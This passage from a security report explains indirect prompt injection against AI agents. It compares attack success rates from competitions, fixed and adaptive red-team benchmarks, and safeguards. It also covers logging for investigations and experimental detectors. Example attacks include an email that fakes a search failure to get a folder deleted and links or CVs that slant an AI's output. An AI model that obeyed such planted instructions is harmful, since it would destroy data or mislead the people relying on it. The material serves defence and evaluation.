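A later competition tested only indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

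The lower overall rate doesn't show that models improved between the competitions, because the scenarios, models and participants all changed. The 2026 results also cover models that their developers have since replaced. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates because a fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy or out of date.

### The same attacks on newer models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, built a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from its competitions, choosing ones that had worked across several models. In the benchmark's 37 scenarios, an attacker tries to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or cause an unintended payment. The results below, which Anthropic published in September 2026, show the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

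| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. These differences are large enough to matter to a buyer, but Anthropic was reporting on its own product. Gray Swan ran the tests, and Anthropic left out models that participants had targeted in the competitions, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. The comparison was still imperfect because only some of the competing models may have had extra safeguards switched on.

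Fable 5.1's score is also based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so two or three more would have changed the rate noticeably. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI's recent models show the same weakness to indirect attacks as the models in the 2025 competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections typed into a chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. If those scores are shares of attacks resisted, about one in 10,000 direct attacks and about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

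Another second-hand report gives a different figure for GPT-6 Astra. The German IT company ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts its failure rate for indirect injection at 8.5% and Opus 5's at 4.8%. The Opus 5 figure matches that model's rate after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, so the Astra figure is probably a 15-attempt rate too. That would put Astra slightly ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash. Astra's 8.5% against Sol's implied 2.87% is not a reliable comparison, because the two figures may come from different tests or allow different numbers of attempts.

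PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services and has an interest in having the hardest test. But if its claim is right, zero successful attacks on another benchmark may mean only that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

### Attackers who adapt

Tests that use a fixed set of attacks measure how well a model resists what attackers have already tried. Real attackers can change their approach when it fails, and Nasr and colleagues found that published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking fail against stronger attacks that adapt to them. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can create "a false sense of security".

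Its system card therefore includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained Shade against older Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then used it against newer models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version made 200 attempts per scenario.

The table gives the attempt-level rate, then how many of the 40 scenarios were broken. "Probes" are a safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. All the models were set to reason before acting.

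| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The stronger attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same scenarios. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the earlier attacker but more vulnerable under the stronger one, so a company that relied on the earlier results to choose between them might have chosen badly.

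Probes cut the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the stronger attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. At 18.21% per attempt, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The probes still help, because an attacker who needs ten emails instead of one gives a security operations centre more chances to notice the attack.

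Anthropic considers this test much harsher than a real attack because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios it faced. Criminals usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and they risk discovery with every failed attempt. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.93% as a forecast, but they are weaker when criminals can buy a widely sold assistant and practise on it in private, or when nobody is watching for failed attempts.

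### Which model answered

The Fable results also include answers from an older model, which may respond in Fable's place when Anthropic's filters for requests related to hacking or dangerous biology block a request. Under the stronger Shade attacker, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

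The filter controlled which attacks reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so the zero success rate does not show that the model is almost immune. The product customers buy also includes the older model, so 56.87% describes it without probes better than zero does. On the fixed benchmark, success rates were similar whether Opus 4.8 answered (0.06%) or Fable 5.1 did (0.07%).

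### Tools, settings and safeguards

The kind of work an agent does can affect how often injections succeed as much as the choice of model does. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a computer's graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

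Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, the number used in Anthropic's September test of computer use. In that test, Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, once in each of two scenarios, and broke one scenario against Opus 5. The models seem to have improved, though the attacker may also have changed. Coding seemed safe in February but was the weaker area by September, after Gray Swan had trained a better attacker for it.

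Small settings also affect the results. On the computer-use test, 0.18% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it reasoned before acting, compared with 3.57% when it did not. Such settings are easy to get wrong. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used reasoning, because a default had changed.

Anthropic's best result came from agents that use a web browser. In a test with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 29 times without safeguards and never with "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines the probes with a second check that can block a dangerous tool call.

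Zero successes in 110 scenarios is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If 2.7% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 110 would still contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. The testers had also developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how auto mode would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

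Tests differ in so many conditions that it is hard to know which one caused a difference in results. To separate their effects, a tester has to change one condition at a time, for example changing the safeguards while keeping the model, task and attacker fixed. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method for doing this, based on a study of 14 models.

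### What a company can take from the figures

A buyer can use these results to compare products, preferably on several tests and with the same number of attempts. It helps to check that a figure is for indirect injection, because a high score on direct attacks is weak evidence that an assistant can safely read strangers' email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, lists prompt injection separately from jailbreaks.

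The results also justify planning for some attacks to succeed. Without safeguards, no Claude model in the September system card stopped every attack, and the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in most coding scenarios even with the probes on. An attack success rate of 1% may be too high for an assistant that can send contracts, while 10% might be tolerable for one that can only accept meeting invitations.

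The number of successful attacks on a company's assistant depends on how many injections it reads as well as how often it obeys them, so these test rates alone can't predict how often it will fail. If it read 500 injected emails in a year and obeyed 0.1% of them, the company could expect one successful attack every two years. At 18.21%, it could expect about 91 a year. The tests support either rate, depending on the model and the attacker, but they don't estimate how many injected emails an assistant will read.

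The company's tasks may also differ from those in the tests. PromptArmor uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, to narrow this gap, but no public benchmark can reproduce one company's mailboxes, tools and permissions. A company can better estimate how often its assistant obeys injected instructions by testing it on a copy of its own set-up with invented data, and repeating the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It would have to check its logs to find out how many injections the assistant reads in real use.

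## What logs record when an AI application is hijacked

When an email containing a prompt injection makes an assistant delete a folder, several systems record parts of the event. The mail server records the message's arrival, the application may record the text it sent to the model, and the storage system records which account deleted the folder. An analyst has to combine these records afterwards and can use only what the company was already keeping. Many systems don't keep the text the model read by default.

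### Six kinds of evidence

The table below groups the signals by what they describe. Some come from the monitoring scheme that Zhang and colleagues proposed in February 2026, and others are standard in security monitoring. Each can also occur in ordinary work.

| Evidence | Possible anomaly | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text read and its origin | A search result contains a command, or a document changed shortly before the assistant read it | A colleague's email asks for something, or someone updated a policy page |
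| Model behaviour | A sudden refusal, a much longer answer or an unusual delay | The supplier changed the model, or the user pasted in a long report |
| Tool calls and their order | A deletion follows a request that needed only a search, or calls fail repeatedly | The task needed an extra step, or a service is down |
| Identity and permission events | The service account signs in from a new address or gains a permission | Engineers moved the application or added a feature |
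| Data accessed | The assistant opens salary files while summarising the morning's mail | The files share keywords with one of the messages |
| Data sent out | The assistant writes to a new recipient or contacts an unfamiliar site | The user asked it to write to a new customer |

Delay and length are weak signals of a small injection. Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking delay, cost and the number of tool calls per prompt, but to detect attacks that overload an application with work. An injected instruction that adds one deletion to a search raises the number of calls from one to two, well within the normal range.

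The order of tool calls is more informative, provided the analyst knows what the user asked for. Even then, an unexpected call may be harmless, because agents often take steps that nobody specified. In a simulated test, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) checked each call against a plan derived from the user's request and flagged 40% of harmless tasks.

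Identity events often show nothing unusual, because a hijacked assistant uses its normal login. They are more useful in a case like Cline's, where the attacker later used a second credential. An analyst who finds a suspicious deletion among the tool calls can't work out why it happened without the text the model read.

### What Zhang and colleagues would monitor

Zhang and colleagues argue that some attacks on these applications will always succeed, so companies should monitor them continuously, as they already monitor laptops and servers. For prompt injection, their scheme covers the user's text, the documents an application retrieves and the output of its tools.

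They would keep the user's raw prompt and search it for suspicious phrases and patterns. Like any filter for known phrases, this misses reworded requests, but it can help after an attack, when the analyst knows some of the wording and wants to find other copies.

The log would list each retrieved document, its rank in the search results and a hash of the passage. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes if anyone edits the text. The log would also record each document's source, author and age. An analyst could then notice that the same page repeatedly appears before safety violations, or that somebody edited a popular public document just before the assistant read it. Rewording the injection doesn't defeat these checks, because neither relies on software recognising its wording.

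The scheme first checks the format of tool output. It flags a reply in the log if a field that should hold "true" or "false" contains a sentence, or if the reply is far longer than usual. A classifier then looks for output that reads like an instruction when it should be data. The log also records where the application placed the outside text in the prompt, because Zhang and colleagues say models are more likely to follow text near the end.

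These checks work better on weather data than on email, because the body of an email is free text and an injected sentence there breaks no format rule. Office email is also full of ordinary requests to send figures or delete old drafts. Zhang and colleagues call command-like language in tool output a strong sign of an attack, but they assume that services return structured data. They ran no experiment, so we don't know how many of these ordinary emails their classifier would flag.

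### One injected email in the log

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a tool to search email. The tool returns a false message that the search has failed, with a request to delete a project folder to clear a cache. Their example ends there, but if the model acted on the request, a company with complete logs might have the records below, shown with invented identifiers.

| Event | Where the record is | Identifiers in the record |
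|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email arrives | Mail server | Message M1, sender |
| An employee asks the assistant to find some emails | Application | Conversation C1, employee |
| The model requests a search | Application | C1, tool call T1 |
| The search succeeds and returns the outsider's email | Search tool | T1, M1 |
| The model requests the deletion of the folder | Application | C1, tool call T2 |
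| The storage system deletes the folder | Storage system | T2, assistant's account |

An analyst would probably start with the missing folder and work backwards. The storage record identifies tool call T2, which leads to the model's request and conversation C1. C1 contains the employee's request, which was only for a search, and the earlier tool call T1. The result of T1 contains message M1, and the mail server's record of M1 shows who sent it and any other employees who received a copy.

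The search record also shows that the email contained a lie. The search had succeeded, so there was no failure to repair and no reason to clear a cache. An analyst who had only the email's text might have mistaken the deletion for clumsy maintenance.

Each link depends on two systems recording the same identifier. Many storage systems record only the account and the time, and an assistant may use one account for all its users. If it was handling 20 requests when the folder disappeared, the analyst would have to guess which one led to the deletion. The developer can prevent this by passing the tool call's identifier to the storage system, or by recording the storage system's own event number in the application's log.

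*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample log entry with more of these links. It connects a tool call to the session, the agent's plan at the time, and the token that gave the agent permission. An analyst could search for every call that used a particular permission after the plan changed. In the email example, that search would find the deletion, because the model added it to the plan only after reading the message.

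### A correct guess is not evidence

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one of these links is missing, using saved runs of agents doing simulated banking tasks in AgentDojo. Before each tool call, the agents had to cite the inputs they relied on, using short labels such as "in-3". A separate table matched each label to a stored record.

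The researchers then gave 64 of these cases to two language models acting as investigators. In one case, an agent had paid a bill and cited in-3 as its basis. The log showed that the account number appeared in the bill, but only the table could prove that in-3 referred to the bill. Without the table, the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

One investigator, Anthropic's Sonnet, found every earlier record that contained the value in question. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required the missing table, it still made a claim about the cited source. The full records showed that 22 of those 26 claims were true, so a test that scored only whether the answers were correct would have missed most of these unsupported claims. Adding the table improved both investigators' answers.

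A security team could easily make the same mistake with the deleted folder. If the search returned five emails and one contained a request to delete something, the team might blame that email without a record showing that the application put it into the prompt before the model generated the deletion request.

Even that record doesn't prove that the email caused the deletion. Yun and colleagues point out that the source an agent cites may not be the one that influenced it. In principle, an analyst could test this by running the request again with and without the email. Yun and colleagues tried this in an earlier pilot, but only one case was suitable, and the unwanted action didn't recur in two runs with the suspect text or in two without it. A model can behave differently on the same input, so a few runs may not be enough to identify the cause.

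Complete records can also leave it unclear whether the user wanted an action. Of the 694 completed runs in the full collection, fixed rules about what the user had authorised classed 23 as incidents and 394 as harmless, and left 277 (40%) unresolved. These were simulated tasks with short, written requests, and real employees are often vaguer about what they want.

### Failed tool calls

David C advises developers to decide what to log by considering what an attacker might want from the system and how they might corrupt it. Besides the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, the log may need to cover requests to other services. Failed calls and requests are worth watching because they may be an attacker's early attempts.

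An outsider often doesn't know what an assistant's functions are called or which folders its account can open, so an early attempt may make the model call a function that doesn't exist or try to delete a folder without permission. The application refuses the request and logs an error. No harm has occurred, but the error is evidence that something caused the model to make the request.

Most such errors will have ordinary causes, such as an expired password, a service outage or a model that got a function's name wrong. The text the model read before the error helps to distinguish these from attacks. An outage affects many users whatever they were reading, while an attacker's attempts should cluster around messages from one sender or around one web page. If three failed deletions on different days each followed an email from the same stranger, an analyst would have good reason to read those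 emails. The log must therefore record failed calls, the values the model tried to pass, and a link to the text it had just read.

Some attackers leave no failed tool calls for the company to find. They may practise on their own copy of a widely sold assistant, or use a function whose name is public. A model that recognises an injection and refuses to act may not request a tool call, so the attempt would appear only in the recorded text or a detector's flag. David C gives no figures for how often failed calls precede a successful attack.

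### A slanted summary

In March 2026, Microsoft published a five-step playbook for investigating what it calls prompt abuse, which includes direct and indirect injection. A company first finds out which AI tools its staff use, including unapproved ones, and then monitors prompts and any sensitive data involved. It restricts what the tools can reach, investigates suspicious cases by comparing AI activity with links and file access, and keeps its controls and staff training up to date.

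Microsoft illustrates the steps with an invented case. A finance employee receives an email with a link to a trusted news site and asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise the article. The article is genuine, but the link contains an instruction to make the summary very negative, and the tool passes the whole link to the model. The employee gets a biased summary despite having done nothing unsafe.

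The tool reads the page the employee chose and writes the summary they asked for. It runs no code, sends no email and transfers no data to the attacker. The tool calls are in the expected order, the login is normal and no confidential file is involved, so most of the signals in the table would look ordinary. The harm comes later, if the employee advises against an investment because of the summary.

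The attack is visible only in the text, where an analyst could find the instruction in the full link or see that the summary doesn't match the article. The mail system may still have the link, but the company probably has no record of the prompt or the summary, because it doesn't manage the tool. It may know only that an employee visited an AI service that morning.

Microsoft concedes in its post that prompt abuse can leave "no obvious trace", but its table of countermeasures lists as an outcome that hidden instructions can't mislead summaries. The invented case doesn't test that claim, and Microsoft sells most of the products in the table. A filter that removes unneeded parts of links would stop this attack, but not an instruction in the article itself.

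The same problem arises whenever an application's output is an opinion. In David C's example, a CV persuades a model to approve the candidate. The application reads the CV and returns a score, as it does for every candidate, so monitoring its actions would miss the attack. A company could look for such cases by having people check a random sample of results against the original documents.

### What products record by default

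The official documentation for three widely used systems shows that a company can easily end up without the text it needs. The table summarises the systems' default settings.

| System | Recorded by default | Needs a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, with auditing on | User, time, files and emails accessed, detection flags, any agent involved | Viewing the conversation text, sending records to the security team's tools |
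| Amazon Bedrock's model invocation log | Nothing | Full prompts and responses, caller's identity, token counts |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Model, type of operation, token counts, some identifiers | Prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results |

Microsoft records Copilot activity automatically if a company has auditing switched on. Microsoft says the records include an identifier for every file or email that Copilot accessed, its sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read or changed it. One flag shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injection in that item, and another shows whether it detected a jailbreak attempt in the user's prompt. Microsoft keeps the records for 180 days by default, though this varies with a company's licence and settings.

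The injection flag is useful because it points to a specific document, but it records only what the detector caught. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier, so a flag that relied on that classifier would not have marked it. The list of accessed items would be more help, because an analyst could see that Copilot had read a stranger's email and a confidential file to answer the same question.

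Microsoft's pages differ on whether the audit log contains the text of conversations. The list of fields includes an identifier and some flags for each message, but no field for its text. According to another page, the audit log captures prompts and responses, and a tool called activity explorer can display them. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that a separate data security product "attempts to retrieve the chat text". A security team should test whether it can retrieve the text of a harmless conversation before it has an incident to investigate.

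The records also have to reach the people who watch for attacks. According to Microsoft, they flow into Defender XDR, its threat-detection platform, only if the customer has enabled a connector. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists further settings for customers who build their own agents. One lets Defender inspect each tool call by a Copilot Studio agent before the call runs, and another collects excerpts of prompts as evidence. Some of these features require an additional licence. Microsoft also charges extra for records for other companies' AI applications, and doesn't collect them until the customer turns on that billing.

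Amazon's Bedrock service lets companies use models from several suppliers in their applications. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that logging of prompts and responses is disabled by default. Once a customer enables it, each entry contains the full request and response and the login used to make the call. The request should include any email the application passed to the model, and the response any deletion command the model generated. The customer's code carries out the deletion, so recording it requires a separate log.

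Bedrock's log is incomplete even when logging is turned on. It covers calls through one of the service's entry points but not another, so applications that use the second leave no entries. Prompts larger than 100 KB go to separate storage, and the log entry contains only a reference to them. A prompt could exceed that size if the assistant has read a few dozen long emails. A SIEM that collects the log entries but not the stored files would lack the text of these longest prompts.

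OpenTelemetry is an open telemetry standard that many software suppliers share. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the details an application should record about each model call and tool call. It makes prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results optional, and advises suppliers not to capture prompts and responses unless the developer opts in. It also includes identifiers for the conversation and the tool call, when available.

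Under those defaults, the log in the email example would show a search followed by a deletion in the same conversation. It wouldn't show which folder the model asked to delete, what the employee had asked for or what the email contained. The analyst would know that the sequence was odd but would have to look elsewhere for the explanation.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, a supplier of AI infrastructure, describes that repository as still in development. Two products advertised as following the standard may therefore use different versions of it, and a detection rule written for one may not work on the other.

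### The agent and its user

When an assistant deletes a folder for an employee, a useful log identifies both the assistant and the employee. Copilot's audit record identifies the user and, when the user was talking to a separate agent, includes that agent's identifier, name and version. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also lists fields for an agent's identifier and name.

Bedrock records the login that called the model. If an application uses one service account for all its users, that login identifies the application, not the employee. The developer can add the employee's identifier as an optional tag, the only field in the entry that Amazon doesn't fill in. Without it, the analyst may know which application asked for the deletion but not whose request started it.

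Microsoft has begun to give agents their own identities. Scalzi explains that each managed agent gets an entry in the company's directory, with a named owner, a login record and a risk score. If an email hijacks the agent, the security team can suspend it without locking the employee out. Defender does not monitor Copilot itself in this way, because Microsoft operates it. Copilot's activity appears in the audit records instead.

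Coding agents that run on a developer's computer are harder to distinguish from the developer because they often use the developer's login. Scalzi describes a Defender feature, still in testing, that collects data directly from a few of these agents, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. Defender can inspect the network traffic of agents that don't offer such access. Without this kind of monitoring, logs may not show whether the agent or the developer deleted a file.

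Even a log that names both the employee and the agent does not name the outsider who wrote the instruction. The record of the deleted folder would show that the assistant acted for the employee, so a manager who read only that line might blame the employee. To clear the employee, the company needs the text of the original request. Yun and colleagues treated what a user had asked for as impossible to determine without the authentic request, even when another document supposedly quoted it. An injected email can include a supposed quotation of this kind.

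### The privacy cost of keeping prompts

OpenTelemetry does not record prompts by default because they are often large and sensitive, storing them costs money, and the law may restrict it. The people who maintain a system may also have no right to see its users' data. If an assistant reads email, its prompts can contain medical details, salary negotiations and complaints about a manager.

A complete prompt log is therefore a second copy of much of the company's mail, one that more people may be able to open. An intruder who couldn't get into the chief executive's mailbox might find the same messages in the log of the assistant that summarises them.

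Storage is the smaller problem for many companies. If an assistant makes 10,000 model calls a day and each prompt is 100 KB, the log grows by about 1 GB a day. Agents add to this because they usually resend the earlier conversation to the model at each step, so the same email may appear in the log many times.

For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the conversation text separately and putting only a reference to it in the log. Analysts can then monitor tool calls without reading anyone's mail, and request access to a particular conversation when something looks wrong. This works when a hijacked application deletes a folder, because the tool calls themselves are suspicious, but it works badly when the application writes a slanted summary, because the tool calls would give an analyst no reason to request the text.

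*Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes of tool inputs and outputs in place of their content. After an attack, an analyst who has the injected email could hash it and find every other time an assistant received exactly the same text. The search would miss copies that differ by even one character, because their hashes would be different. If the attacker or the mail system has deleted the original email, the analyst can't recover its text from the hash. Hashing also protects short values such as folder names poorly, since anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

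Microsoft says it removes sensitive information from the prompt excerpts it collects, a claim Scalzi reports with some scepticism. Redaction helps only if the software detects what is sensitive, and it may also remove details an investigation needs, such as the account number in a fraudulent payment request.

A company can also keep the text for a short time and the rest of the record for longer. How long it should keep the text depends on how quickly it discovers attacks. The attacks through Instagram's support assistant went on for 44 days before Meta discovered them, so a company that kept prompts for 30 days would have lost those from the first two weeks. Keeping prompts for a year would cover most investigations, but it would also leave a year of employees' conversations for an intruder to find.

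## How well detectors perform in experiments

In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems*, Alshammari and Alsaleh (2026) describe a detector that a security operations centre could add to its existing tools. They put a gateway, a program that every request and reply passes through, in front of Phi-3 Mini, a small language model. The gateway sent a record of each exchange to the widely used Elastic SIEM. The detector had three layers: a keyword filter in the gateway, four rules in the SIEM, and a statistical model of harmless exchanges.

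### Four rules and a boundary

Each rule covers the previous 60 seconds. The last column shows how many attacks each rule caught that the keyword filter had missed.

| Rule | When it raises an alert | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword burst | A session contains more than three phrases that tell the model to override its instructions | 28 |
| Refusal deviation | The model's refusal rate in a session is more than two standard deviations from the baseline | 41 |
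| Token spike | The amount of text exceeds 1.5 times the recent median | 7 |
| Document origin | High-risk sources appear in more than two sessions | 5 |

The first three rules are suited to catching an attacker who types repeated attempts into a chat. Only the last rule covers documents the application retrieves, and it added five of the 81 detections. It requires the company to already know that a source is risky, so it is better suited to a known bad document that many people open than to a stranger's first email.

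The third layer is a one-class support vector machine, which learns only from harmless events, whereas an ordinary classifier also needs examples of attacks. It draws a boundary around the harmless events and flags whatever falls outside. This suits a company with plenty of normal traffic and few recorded attacks.

Seven numbers describe each exchange:

- its length in tokens
- the entropy of the reply, which measures how unpredictable the text is
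- whether the model refused
- the response time
- the number of suspicious keywords
- a score from another detector
- a risk score

The software rescales each number by its usual spread, so that a delay in milliseconds and a count of keywords are comparable.

In its standard form, the method solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νN)) Σ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i

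Here xᵢ is one of N harmless examples, and φ is a transformation that lets the boundary curve. The product w·φ(xᵢ) is the example's score, ρ is the score it needs to count as normal, and ξᵢ measures any shortfall. A large ρ and a small w tighten the boundary, while the middle term penalises harmless examples left outside. The setting ν balances the two and caps the share of training examples that can fall outside. Alshammari and Alsaleh used 1,200 examples and set ν to 0.05, so the boundary could exclude at most 60.

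The score depends on how similar a new exchange is to the training examples. The similarity between two exchanges x and y is exp(−0.1‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 when they are identical. It falls to about 0.41 if they differ by three standard deviations in one of the seven numbers, and to about 0.002 if they differ that much in all seven. A harmless but unusual request can therefore fall outside the boundary too.

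### What the three layers caught

The test used 900 malicious prompts and 200 harmless ones.

| Layers in use | Attacks caught | Recall | False alarms | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 | 54% | 6 | 3% |
| Filter and rules | 567 | 63% | 14 | 7% |
| Filter, rules and support vector machine | 729 | 81% | 22 | 11% |

The support vector machine caught 162 more attacks, twice as many as the rules had added, and raised eight more false alarms, the same increase as with the rules. The average time to an alert also fell from 4.1 to 2.3 seconds, because the method classifies each exchange on its own, while the rules trigger only after a pattern appears.

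The paper's main result is an F1 score of 0.883. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and it depends heavily on the proportion of attacks in the test. Here 82% of the prompts were malicious, so a program that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.900. Alshammari and Alsaleh describe the mix as a deliberate stress test and put more weight on recall and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the mix in this way. But the test included only 200 harmless prompts, so random variation alone leaves a plausible range of about 7% to 16% for the false positive rate.

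They also report that the attack success rate fell from 46% to 19%. These figures are the shares of attacks that the detector missed, 414 and 171 out of 900. They are a poor measure of how often attacks succeeded. The model may refuse a malicious request that the detector missed, and a detected attack may already have succeeded, because the monitoring records exchanges without changing the replies.

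Alshammari and Alsaleh make an arithmetic error in estimating the analysts' workload. They calculate that 10,000 queries a day would produce about 110 false alerts a month. But if nearly all the queries are harmless, an 11% false positive rate would produce about 1,100 false alerts a day. At the paper's figure of 15 minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 275 hours a day, not 27.5 hours a month.

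### Why the result may not carry over to a service account

Alshammari and Alsaleh took their malicious prompts from *CySecBench* (2025), a collection of 12,662 requests for code that could be used in cyberattacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) lists it among 13 collections for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. In those tests the user makes the harmful request, which is closer to jailbreaking than to an email that hijacks somebody else's assistant. Alshammari and Alsaleh label 180 of their 900 prompts as indirect injections in retrieved documents, but don't explain how they turned requests for malicious code into injected documents.

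The harmless test prompts came from Stanford Alpaca, a public set of instructions for training chat models, while the 1,200 training examples came from the gateway's own history. Three sources may differ in topic, length and style, and a detector can use those differences without recognising an attack. Of the attacks that only the support vector machine caught, 74% combined a high-entropy reply with a slow response. This combination might be a sign of manipulation, but it might also occur when a model writes code. A test with many harmless programming requests would help separate the two explanations.

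The different sources could also have raised the false positive rate, because the harmless test prompts may have differed from the gateway traffic used to train the model. The direction of the overall bias is therefore unclear. Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge the problem and add that they tested only one language model and did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

The choice of features matters even more for a hijacked service account, because none of the seven numbers identifies the tool an agent called, the file it opened or the recipient of a message. The gateway records tool calls, but the support vector machine doesn't use them. If an injected email makes an assistant delete a folder, all seven numbers may look ordinary. Alshammari and Alsaleh leave agents with tools to future work. Their experiment shows that a SIEM can collect and combine records from a language model,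 but not that it would detect this deletion.

### Learning a fixed workflow

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses the input and output of each tool call and the order of the calls. A gateway can record all of this without access to the model or its prompts.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis helps a clinic direct patients to the right department. It normally extracts keywords from the patient's description, analyses the symptoms and then consults one or more departments. TraceAegis uses past runs to arrange the tools in levels. The keyword tool comes first and the analysis tool second, while orthopaedics and psychiatry share a level because the agent may consult them in either order. The system then divides each run into short units, such as keywords, analysis, orthopaedics.

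A language model summarises what the units have in common as conditions, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis checks a new run in two stages. It first looks for any unit that never appeared in normal runs, such as a consultation before the symptoms have been read. If it finds none, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this check.

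Liu and colleagues tested the system on the clinic agent and on another that handles purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had a new and malicious sequence, and half had a familiar sequence whose contents didn't fit together. As a baseline, they asked the same language models to judge the runs without the learned structure. The table shows recall, then the false positive rate. The published accuracy figures imply that each test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, so the false positive rate can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

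| Agent and language model | Model alone | With TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78%, 5% | 96%, 3% |
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78%, 2% | 97%, 8% |
| Clinic, Gemma-3-27B | 76%, 52% | 93%, 36% |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76%, 4% | 93%, 7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49%, 2% | 93%, 6% |
| Purchasing, Gemma-3-27B | 35%, 1% | 71%, 22% |

TraceAegis raised recall in all six comparisons but also raised the false positive rate in four. The choice of language model made a large difference. With Gemma, the system flagged more than a third of the clinic's normal runs.

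The levels contributed more than the conditions. With DeepSeek-V3, removing the levels lowered the F1 score on the clinic data from 0.965 to 0.756, and removing the conditions lowered it to 0.908. Without the levels, the language model tended to merge visits to several departments into one jumbled rule.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on a working agent that looks for flaws in software. The company's testers planted 140 abnormal sequences, and the system found 132 of them (94.3%). In one sequence, the agent wrote its report before verifying the flaw. Of these experiments, this one came closest to normal business use, but the anomalies were planted and it measured only recall.

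The company's agent always followed the same five stages, which makes departures easy to define. An email assistant has no such routine, so a system that flags every unfamiliar sequence would probably raise many false alarms, at least until it had recorded a lot of normal work.

### Comparing actions with the task

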